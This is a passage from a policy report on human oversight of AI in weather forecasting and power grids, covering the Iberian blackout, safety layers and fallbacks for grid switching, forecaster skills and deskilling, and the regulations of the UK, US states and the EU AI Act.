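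DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks is therefore a reason to change forecasters' work but not a good reason to remove them. Experiments in which people and AI did different parts of a task weakly support this. A weather service could start from the best model's track, require forecasters to record a reason whenever they depart from it, and have them spend the time saved on the warning.

Track errors don't measure how well forecasters decide and communicate, so a service would have to assess that separately. It could check how many hours of notice people received, how many people understood the warning and how many left when they should have. It could also compare forecasters' edits by lead time. If their changes usually made the five-day track worse but improved the one-day track, they could leave the longer forecast alone and concentrate on the final day, when aircraft and satellites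 show them what the storm is doing.

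## Power grids, where some decisions are too fast for people

Staff in a grid control room may have only seconds to decide, whereas hurricane forecasters can wait six hours to see whether a predicted track shifts again. Some grid equipment has to act within a fraction of a second. People can still control that equipment by deciding beforehand what it may do, as grid engineers did long before AI.

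### Why wind and solar power make balancing harder

Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe, starts to fall. A gas plant can raise its output on request, but a wind or solar farm depends on the weather, and other plants or batteries have to cover any error in the forecast of its output. Most wind and solar farms also connect through electronics rather than through the heavy spinning machinery whose momentum slows a change in frequency.

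Electric cars, electric heating and small local generators add to the uncertainty, according to *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), a report by the British government's AI adviser for clean energy. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of instructions Britain's national control room issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

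Grid tasks differ greatly in how much time they leave for a person:

| Time available | Task | What usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: disconnecting a faulty line | A relay with fixed settings |
| Seconds | Frequency control: adjusting output | Automatic controls at power plants and batteries |
| Minutes | Switching lines and voltage equipment | Staff, with advice from software |
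| Hours | Planning which plants will run | Staff, using forecasts |

Most of the automatic equipment in the first two rows follows fixed rules that engineers set in advance. AI could take over part of the switching, with a person either in the loop or on the loop.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because the voltage rose too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it.

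The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces one second after that. Losing generators that had been absorbing reactive power raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe's, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

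The panel did not list AI among the causes. It blamed a combination of faults, including generators that did too little to control voltage and protection settings that did not match the rules or the grid's needs. Spain also relied on staff to connect its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time. According to Power Magazine, they had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

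Automation did not prevent the blackout either. Systems in both countries automatically cut off some customers, which is the right response when generation falls short. But high voltage caused this blackout, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines more lightly loaded.

The grid companies had more time before the collapse, as the first significant voltage swings began two hours earlier, at 10:30. According to pv magazine, staff had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. A warning tool with no authority to act could have helped during those two hours, and it would not have needed AI. The panel considers existing technology sufficient for its recommendations, such as better voltage control by generators.

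### One switching action, from proposal to review

Suppose three lines carry 900 MW from a windy coast to a city, and each can safely carry 500 MW. The wind picks up and line A reaches 520 MW, which it can carry for perhaps 15 minutes before overheating. The grid company could order the wind farms to produce less. It could also change the connections inside a substation so that more power flows through the other two lines. An AI program proposes a way to do this.

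Engineers have already decided which switches the program may operate, how often, and how much power each line may carry. The program can't change those limits. Its first proposal stays within them, since line A would drop to 420 MW.

The next step is the N-1 check, which grid companies also apply to decisions made by people. The grid must keep working if it loses any one line, generator or transformer, so a computer simulates losing each one in turn and recalculates the flows. For simplicity, this example assumes that when one of the three lines fails, its power splits equally between the other two. The figures are invented and in megawatts.

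| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 520 | 230 | 150 |
| First proposal | 420 | 300 | 180 |
| First proposal, if line B fails | 570 | 0 | 330 |
| Second proposal | 340 | 290 | 270 |
| Second proposal, if line B fails | 485 | 0 | 415 |

The first proposal fails because losing line B would put 570 MW on line A. The program's second proposal spreads the power more evenly. Losing line B is still the worst case, but line A would then carry 485 MW, so the second proposal passes.

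The command now goes to an independent safety layer, a separate program that can reject it. If a crew were repairing one of the switches but the AI's data still showed it as available, the safety layer could find the repair in the maintenance log and block the command. The safety layer would be much less useful if it relied on the same data as the AI, because it would repeat the AI's mistakes. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, suggests several independent ways to monitor an AI system, including a second AI of a different design, a running simulation of the equipment, and conventional safety systems.

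After the switches move, the control system compares the actual flows with the predicted ones. If the flow on line A has not dropped to about 340 MW within two minutes, or the AI stops responding, the fallback restores the old connections and orders the wind farms to cut their output. If the flows shrink in proportion, the cut needed to pass the N-1 check is just over 190 MW, about a fifth of the total. The fallback is safe but wastes a lot of wind power. The relays that protect each line work throughout without the AI.

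Engineers later review the log, including the rejected proposal. One rejection means little, but if the safety checks rejected 5% of proposals in one month and 30% in the next, the grid or the data has probably changed in a way the program can't handle. The engineers could then narrow the program's limits or switch it off.

In this example, the computing might take seconds and the line allowed 15 minutes, so a person could have approved the command. The case for letting the program act by itself is stronger when staff would face hundreds of such commands a day and could only glance at each.

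The blackout also exposed gaps in this kind of control. The N-1 check covers the loss of one element, but Spain lost three groups of generators within 20 seconds. The check also depends on what engineers assume about the equipment. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, says that its calculations that day assumed all generators met the technical rules, but that some did not absorb reactive power as required. The company has an interest in blaming the generators, and the panel's findings also cover the company's own practices. On either account, an unsafe action by an AI program could have passed a check that used the same assumptions. Somebody has to test whether the generators behave as the model assumes.

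### Learned switching programs

One reason to use AI for switching is that a conventional program can't check every possible grid layout in a few minutes. If a substation has six lines or other connections, and each can attach to either of two shared conductors, there are 2⁵ = 32 different layouts. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰, or about a million billion, combinations.

Researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that score well. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) bases its approach on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) builds physical knowledge into the learning.

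The main public test is a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the French grid company RTE and its partners set them up as an open benchmark, and entrants used reinforcement learning and hybrid methods. Each entry runs a simulated grid and has to prevent a blackout as demand and generation change. One round also scored entries on whether they alerted a human operator when they were likely to fail, which is closer to how a control room might use them.

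A high score in these competitions is not evidence that a program can run a real grid. Much of the research concerns steady-state control, which deals with power flows after the grid has settled, whereas the Iberian blackout developed through voltage changes within seconds. A stronger test would run the program in shadow mode on a real grid and measure how often safety checks rejected its proposals, how often staff found a better action, and how much wind power it would have saved.

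In 2026, AI in live grid operation mostly advises staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid manager ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives staff real-time recommendations. Britain's system operator is working on AI for its control room through Project Volta. The UK government says some of the operator's AI tools for forecasting, optimisation and decision support are already useful in operation, while others are still in development. Yu reported in June 2026 that automatic execution of grid functions within set limits was "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world". Yu also found that many promising projects never get past the trial stage, partly because one company bears the cost and risk while the whole system benefits.

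AI is less restricted at the edges of the grid. British companies already use it to manage electric car charging, where a mistake hardly matters unless it affects a great many cars. In Spain, rapid changes in the output of some generators caused rapid changes in voltage, and the panel also listed the loss of generators under 1 MW, such as household solar panels, as a contributing factor. Software that changed the charging of many cars at once could conceivably have a similar effect, so a grid company would need to limit the combined change as well as each device.

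### Ofgem's guidance and the American white paper

In the second version of its AI guidance, published on 13 May 2026, Ofgem says AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", so the people and equipment around the AI have to provide much of a grid's reliability. For AI that controls physical equipment, Ofgem recommends using guardrails that keep the system in a safe state and training staff to recognise a malfunction and intervene. It also warns that a wrongly timed shutdown could set off a cascade of failures. Switching off the AI is therefore only safe if a tested fallback can take over.

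Energy companies do not have to follow this advice. Ofgem encourages them to adopt it as good practice, alongside the licence conditions that already bind them. It prefers to regulate outcomes because detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. That is a reasonable argument against prescribing a type of model, but a much weaker one against requiring a fallback or an N-1 check. The Spanish case also shows the danger of expectations without consequences, since conventional generators there faced no financial penalty for missing their reactive power target, and some missed it.

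Ofgem considers the existing framework appropriate for AI. The British government is less sure, because many energy rules were written when software was predictable and unchanging. Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, published in September 2026, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy. The government planned to respond in a national strategy before the end of the year. In August, Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favoured decisions led by people and assisted by AI, but those discussions were about investment decisions, which don't have to be made in seconds.

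The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main grids, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association reports that the paper responds to the rush of new AI products and the growing complexity of the grid. The white paper creates no duties, but NERC's binding standards apply to a grid company whether or not it uses AI, and certified staff still make the decisions in the control room.

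### Montana's law and California's failed bills

Montana came close to requiring that companies using AI to control critical infrastructure be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The requirement was in the original bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains. The draft published by the Montana Legislature (2025) would also have required companies to have and test a fallback for running the facility without AI, and to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause.

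Legislators removed these duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*). The law now in force, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The company writes this policy after deploying the system, with no deadline. A plan prepared under federal rules also meets the requirement. One of the suggested frameworks is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

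It is also unclear which grid software the law covers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment. A demand forecast might well fall outside the law, and a company could argue that a routine switching command does too.

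California's SB 833 went further on paper. The July 2025 version (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025) would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve each action before it took effect. If prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. This exception is sensible for fast grid controls, but the bill did not require agencies using it to have operating limits, an independent safety layer or a fallback. Someone would still have had to watch the AI in real time, but the bill did not require that this person be able to stop it, or say how often reviews had to happen. Legislators had also dropped an earlier duty to report serious AI incidents, within four hours if the danger was continuing.

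SB 833 covered only state agencies, while private utilities own much of California's grid. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate what that oversight, or the bill's assessments and reports, would cost. A California Legislature analysis put CAL FIRE's costs for these at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on staffing. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and the legislative session has since ended, so it never became law.

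A second bill, SB 1011, would have filled the gap by covering electric and gas utilities. As introduced, it required them to let qualified staff override or change the output of automated decision systems, and required human approval in certain cases (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). It did not become law either. It cleared a committee vote in May, but its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file two weeks later (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

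## The skills operators need

California's SB 1011 would have let qualified staff override AI systems, but that power helps only if staff can tell when to use it. Operators need to know how to interpret probabilities, recognize where the model is weak, spot implausible outputs, judge local effects, override the AI system and work without it. The World Meteorological Organization's international standards for weather forecasters cover much of this, but it wrote them with physics-based models in mind. North American grid operators must be certified, but certification doesn't require any knowledge of AI.

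### One night on a flood desk

In this invented example, a forecaster starts a shift at 10 p.m. covering a mountain valley. About 120 mm of rain in a night usually floods the town there, and the weather service issues a warning when the chance of a flood reaches 15%. Six of the AI model's 50 forecasts show that much rain, so the raw estimate is 12%. That is below the threshold, but it still means a flood on about one such night in eight.

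The service's records show that the model's probabilities are about right on most nights but too low when an atmospheric river brings the rain. One will bring tonight's rain, so the forecaster gives more weight to the physics-based forecast.

Operators need to be able to check a model's starting conditions against observations. Suppose a new AI run cuts the chance of a flood to 2%. The forecaster compares the run's starting conditions with satellite images and rain gauges, and finds that the rain band is 80 km too far north. Physics-based models have faults like this too. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The role of the forecaster* shows two models' pressure maps of the 2006 storm Gordon beside a different map that a forecaster drew from satellite images and observations.

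The forecaster also knows that a fire burned the slopes above the town last summer. Burned soil absorbs less water, so the forecaster estimates that 90 mm of rain would now cause a flood. The model predicts only rainfall and has no data on the fire. At 12:30 a.m. the forecaster issues a warning despite the 2% figure and records the reasons, so that the service can later check whether such overrides tend to be right.

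Suppose the AI forecasts stop arriving at 2 a.m. Gauges show that 40 mm of rain has fallen. Radar shows steady rain of about 20 mm an hour, and the back edge of the rain band is 60 km away, approaching at 20 km an hour. At that speed, the rain would last three more hours and bring the total to 100 mm, enough for a flood. This crude calculation justifies keeping the warning in force, but a forecaster who had never practised it might struggle to do it at that hour.

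### What WMO expects of forecasters

The *Compendium of WMO Competency Frameworks* (WMO, 2019, last updated in November 2025) includes a framework for public weather forecasters. Under it, forecasters should be able to monitor the situation, forecast, warn of hazards, communicate with users and ensure the quality of the service.

A newer document, WMO's *Numerical Weather Prediction Skills and Knowledge for Operational Meteorologists*, adds five skills for interpreting model output. Forecasters should be able to gather the data, assess the model's recent performance, analyse observations, decide how far to trust the output and work out the range of possible outcomes. A WMO panel was still reviewing this document in February 2026.

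Neither the public forecasters' framework nor the newer document mentions AI. Most of their content still applies to it, with some gaps:

| Skill | What the WMO documents include | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading probabilities | Interpreting ensembles and their past scores | Little |
| Knowing weak points | Known errors and recent performance | Training years, smoothing, storms missing from the training data |
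| Spotting implausible output | Comparing models with observations and each other | AI models that share the same errors |
| Judging local effects | Terrain, land cover and likely impacts | Little |
| Overriding | Adjusting for a model's limitations | Systems that act before anyone has reviewed the output |
| Working without the system | Contingency procedures | Practice at forecasting without AI |

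The newer document also assumes that forecasters know how a model represents clouds and takes in observations. That knowledge helps them explain a physics-based model's errors. An AI model has no equations for clouds, so its users need to know which years of data it was trained on and which errors the training penalised.

WMO's *Implementing a Competency Framework* explains how to assess staff. An assessor can watch a forecaster at work, run a simulation, set a quiz or review a portfolio of past forecasts. The assessor then judges the forecaster "competent" or "not yet competent" in each area. Ideally, the assessor tests each criterion at least twice, in different contexts. Some countries reassess aviation forecasters every six or twelve months, while others do so in depth only every five years, with lighter checks in between.

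Fleming and Milton (2018) explain in *The WMO Competency Framework for Weather Forecasters* that regular testing is mandatory for aviation weather staff, but that WMO only recommends it for frameworks that are not internationally regulated. For example, a forecaster who warns an airport about fog must pass regular tests, but WMO does not require this of a forecaster who warns a town about a flood.

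WMO is aware that its standards need updating. In WMO's *Report of the 12th Meeting (EC-CDP-12)* (2026), members of its capacity development panel emphasized that growing reliance on AI must not dilute forecasters' core competencies. Bouchet's *Update on WMO AI Activities and Capacity Development Actions* (2026) lists a proposal to update the frameworks as AI applications mature. WMO was also developing a training plan based on forecasting and warning work instead of "abstract AI theory".

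### Certification of grid operators

In North America, NERC's binding standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the main grids to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. Candidates take an exam on subjects such as balancing supply and demand, controlling voltage and handling emergencies. To stay certified, operators must complete continuing education over a three-year cycle, some of it in simulations. A separate standard, PER-005, requires employers to train them for the specific tasks of the job.

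AI is not one of the areas of competency in PER-003. An operator could therefore hold a valid certificate without ever rejecting an AI program's switching proposal. Simulator training would be a good place to practise this. Trainers could mix sound proposals with ones that fail the N-1 check or use a switch that a crew is repairing. They could then count the bad proposals operators accept and the good ones they reject.

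### Does relying on automation weaken skill?

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline of a skill through disuse. Meteorologists worried about it long before AI. In 1977 Len Snellman, a scientific manager in the US National Weather Service, called forecasters' growing dependence on computer guidance a "meteorological cancer". The blog post *Chuck Doswell comments* (2011) quotes Snellman's complaint that forecasters were working "more as communicators and less as meteorologists".

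The most relevant experiment took place in Winnipeg in early 2001. *Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes how three forecasters spent two weeks preparing public forecasts for Canada's prairie provinces. They started from the text of an automated forecast but could see no other model data, only observations such as radar, satellite images and weather-balloon measurements. Their forecasts were better than the automated ones and significantly better than the official ones, whose forecasters could use all the model data.

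The forecasting centre repeated the experiment a few months later with similar results, and more than a dozen other groups then completed a one-week version. Every group's forecasts were much better than the automated ones and at least slightly better than the official ones. A book review in the CMOS Bulletin reports the conclusion that forecasters had become too dependent on models and that retraining improved their performance.

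The results are better evidence of overreliance than of deskilling. The forecasters improved within a week or two, so their skills were probably unused rather than lost. They may also have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment. Weather models have improved greatly since 2001, so forecasters who ignored them today might not do as well, especially when forecasting several days ahead.

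The best-known field evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 19 experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI came into routine use, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomized trial found that the same class of AI did not improve detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the result contested and describes the other evidence as a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

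Laboratory experiments can control conditions better, but they measure learning over a short period, not the decline of professional skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available part of the time. They asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. Later skill was more closely linked to how much people had kept reasoning on their own than to how often they had asked for help.

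*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that reports a similar pattern. In several studies, people performed better while using generative AI, but they had no advantage once they stopped using it and sometimes did worse.

None of this shows how much skill a flood forecaster or grid operator would lose after five years of using AI. But a service that relies on its staff as the fallback needs to know whether they can still do the job, and it can find out by testing them without the AI.

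### Practice without the AI

The most direct remedy is to bring back the practice that AI has displaced, as *AI as Teammate* recommends. Project Phoenix became a formal training programme for all meteorologists at the Winnipeg centre, and Canada's national weather service later adopted it. A modern version could withhold AI forecasts from meteorologists for a week, or have them replay a past storm without the AI output.

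Withholding the AI from a forecaster on live duty could make public warnings worse. A safer method is for the forecaster to write down a forecast before seeing the AI's, then look at both and issue the final version. The public still gets the benefit of the AI, and the extra step takes perhaps ten minutes. The forecaster should skip it when a flash flood may be an hour away.

This method also produces three forecasts to score: the forecaster's first version, the AI's and the final one. Suppose the final forecasts still predict 80% of floods, but the share predicted by the forecasters' first versions falls from 65% to 50% over three years. The public wouldn't notice the decline until the AI failed, but the service could see it in its records and schedule more practice.

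Software that gives operators feedback on how they use AI might also help them keep their skills. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received such feedback while using an AI assistant performed close to people who had never had the assistant on a later test without AI. The experiment did not involve professional forecasters, so a weather service would have to test the idea on its own staff.

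Recent graduates may need more than occasional drills. An experienced forecaster can recover a neglected skill, but someone who has always started from the AI's answer may never have learned it. New staff could spend their first months forecasting from observations and physics-based models, with an experienced colleague reviewing their work.

### Weather services with few staff

Cheap AI forecasts may help poor countries most, because many can't afford to run a large physics-based model. Staff in Malawi ran the Bris model on a computer that cost about $5,000 (Bouchet, 2025, *Update on WMO AI for Weather Activities and Capacity Development Considerations*). Finding time to train staff can be harder than buying the computer.

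Keeping one person at a forecast desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Five forecasters working 40 hours each provide 200, which leaves 32 spare hours a week, or 1,664 a year. If each forecaster takes five weeks' leave, 664 hours remain for sickness, training and everything else. A two-week course for all five would use 400 of those hours. If the law barred the forecasters from using AI forecasts until all five had qualified, the service might reasonably decide to carry on without AI, and the public would lose any improvement AI offered.

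Large services are short of skills too. 薛, 郭 and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能气象融合应用技术培训需求分析与思考*, surveyed 164 people working in weather services across China. 64% had worked with AI for less than a year, and 65% said that high barriers to entry and a lack of training held them back. More than 80% said that a shortage of specialists was limiting their organisation's work on AI. The survey was completed by mid-2024, so experience has probably grown since.

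Regulation that requires operators to have certain skills could also provide the means to learn them. *The Impact of AI on NHMS activities* (Bouchet, Stav and Honda, 2025) reports that participants at a WMO conference proposed courses developed with regional centres and local universities, WMO-certified training, and scholarships in AI. Participants also warned that small services struggle to free resources for courses, and that staff may lose new skills if they can't use them afterwards. Training staff on their service's own system during ordinary shifts would help with both problems.

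Services could also share some of the skills. A regional centre could test a model for ten countries, send each country a short list of the model's known faults, and keep a specialist on call. But someone in each country still has to know which slope burned last summer and have the authority to issue the warning. Each service would need a plan for nights when it can't reach the regional centre.

WMO's guidance lets small organisations use lighter forms of assessment, such as supervisors' reports, self-assessment and a portfolio of forecasts. Self-assessment is a weak check on people who use AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites experiments in which people scored higher on reasoning with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. A regional centre could score the portfolio instead, which would take forecasters little time.

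Lighter rules could leave the poorest countries with the least-checked forecasts. While staff are still training, they could follow the same staged approach that suits a new system, using AI forecasts to add warnings but not to cancel them.

### Managers and regulators

The manager who buys a system needs to understand why a claim of 99% accuracy may mean nothing, but doesn't need to be able to forecast a flood. The manager also has to write a contract that gives the service access to test results, notice of updates and a fallback if the supplier withdraws, and must decide whether the service needs the product at all. Ghosh, Chugh and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations Report of the Expert Engagement Group on AI and Climate*, criticise a habit of "build first, find uses later", which leads organisations to adopt large general-purpose models where simpler ones would do. They recommend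 independent evaluation and stronger institutional capacity to interpret AI results.

Bouchet and colleagues list software development, computer operations and data curation as further skills for services that build their own models, whereas staff who use existing models need to run them and interpret the output. A small service would waste scarce time by sending every forecaster on a programming course.

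Regulators need the skills to judge evidence. They should be able to recognise a test that left out the worst storms, read an override log, and work out after an accident whether the model, the operator or the procedure failed. Without these skills, they may approve whatever paperwork the provider submits. WMO's compendium has no framework for regulators or for managers who buy forecasting systems. A general duty of AI literacy, like the one in the EU's AI Act, doesn't specify what either group must be able to do.

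## What the European Union's AI Act covers and leaves out

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for software that decides where to send rescue crews in a flood, but almost none for the model that predicts the flood. The Act classifies AI systems by their intended use and lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight. Dispatching rescue crews is on the list, but weather and flood forecasting are not.

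The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems, changing the definition of a safety component and weakening the duty to train staff.

### How the Act sorts systems

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, allows high-risk systems under conditions, and leaves most other AI almost unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or because it is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and essential public services. Most AI in climate response can be high-risk only through Annex III.

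The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. In the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Florence School of Regulation expected a final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

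The provider's stated purpose for the system determines its risk class. Adding a person who approves every output does not change the class, because the purpose stays the same. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

Under an exemption the Commission calls the "filter", the high-risk duties don't apply to a system with a listed use if it only carries out a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Providers decide whether their system qualifies, but they have to document their reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. In the Commission's view, recommending what to do in a specific case also doesn't count as preparing for an assessment.

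### Duties for high-risk systems

Suppose a company sells software that decides which flooded streets get rescue boats first. The text of the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the company these duties, among others:

- It must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life (Article 9). One such risk is that the worst-hit streets make few emergency calls because their phones have failed.
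- Its data must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and as free of errors as possible (Article 10). Training only on city floods would be a problem if the buyer serves mountain villages.
- It must write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12).
- The system must be suitably accurate and able to cope with faults (Article 15). The Act sets no minimum score, so it doesn't say how many urgent calls the software may misjudge.

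Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the software so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough, so the rule can work for a grid program that acts within seconds. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

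Article 14 covers what supervisors are able to do, but its weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch or how many good outputs they make worse. Experiments on people working with AI give little reason to assume that their supervision will produce good results.

The fire service that buys the software is the deployer. *Article 26*, as reproduced on the European Commission's page, requires the service to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them support. The service must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it seems dangerous.

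According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, public bodies, including public fire services, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most listed systems. The assessment covers who could be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise the system and what happens if something does go wrong. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so a grid company would not have to do this.

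Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a grid or dispatch system, the provider does this check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. The provider or the buyer therefore decides whether anyone else tests software that dispatches rescue crews.

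Providers also have few technical standards to check against. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

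### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, so it covers a weather service even if its flood model is not high-risk. Originally, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the amendment, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

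EU legislators made the change because the original duty burdened smaller companies in particular and, in their view, did not suit some organisations. The measures must still take account of people's experience and the setting in which they use the AI, so a general lesson on chatbots would be a poor choice for a flood desk. But a service could now comply by running a reasonable course, even if nobody on the desk could name the model's weak points afterwards. The amendment kept Article 26's stricter requirement for competent supervisors, which applies only to high-risk systems.

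### Three conditions for infrastructure

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that an AI system in a power grid must meet three conditions to be high-risk under the draft guidelines. It must be intended as a safety component. It must help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure: electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic, and critical digital services such as data centres. Finally, the national government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience.

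The third condition means that the same software can be high-risk at one company and not at another. Suppose two grid companies buy the same program to help decide when to shut down part of the network. The government has designated the first, which serves most of the country, but not the second, which serves a few valleys. Only the first company's use is high-risk. This makes some sense because a failure at the larger company would affect many more people, but a wrong shutdown could be just as dangerous for a patient on a ventilator in one of the valleys.

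The provider may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because a company does not have to reveal its designation. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical entity can demand this in its contract without explaining why.

A court may reject the Commission's conclusion that the user must also be a designated entity. The Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to assets, networks and systems needed for an essential service rather than to the user.

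The first condition is harder to apply. The amended Act defines a safety component as a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like efficiency, convenience or performance, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

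The Commission wrote its draft before this amendment became law, and its reading is narrower. It looks for a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and it also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. This could reward companies that have a good backup, but a system left out of the high-risk class for this reason is also exempt from the Act's detailed duties, so those duties would not require anyone to show that the backup works.

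### Five systems, step by step

To classify a system, a provider first checks whether the system's purpose is on the list, then applies the other two conditions if the system is for infrastructure, and finally checks the exemption. The classifications below follow the draft guidelines, or the list itself where the draft has no matching example.

| System | Nearest listed use | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
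| Grid anomaly detector | Electricity supply | Sometimes |
| Demand forecaster | Electricity supply | No |
| Dispatcher of emergency crews | Emergency response | Yes |
| Public flood-warning model | Emergency response | No |
| Carbon-accounting tool | None | No |

The anomaly detector is the hardest case to classify. One that looks for unusual voltage swings, like those that began two hours before the Iberian blackout, helps operate an electricity grid, so it passes the first step. It is less clear whether it is a safety component, because the European Commission's examples support opposite answers. The Commission treats a detector as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category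 a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads, because the tool is one precaution among several.

In all three cases, software could warn a person who then decides what to do. A provider could probably describe the same voltage detector to fit any of the examples. If the detector counts as a safety component, it is high-risk only at a critical entity. According to McCann FitzGerald, the exemption is unlikely to apply, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow or preparatory task.

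The demand forecaster fails at the second step. It helps a grid company plan, but other equipment handles the core safety functions, so the Commission does not consider it a safety component. The draft also excludes a related program that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in this program could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it sees no direct link to harm. A court could reach a different conclusion under the amended Act if it found that such a failure would endanger health and safety.

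The dispatcher is high-risk because the list includes systems that send out emergency services or set their priorities. This entry has no critical-entity condition, so it covers a small town's fire service as well as a capital's. Software that only advises can also be high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and gives a clear recommendation on where to place staff, even though people still make the decision.

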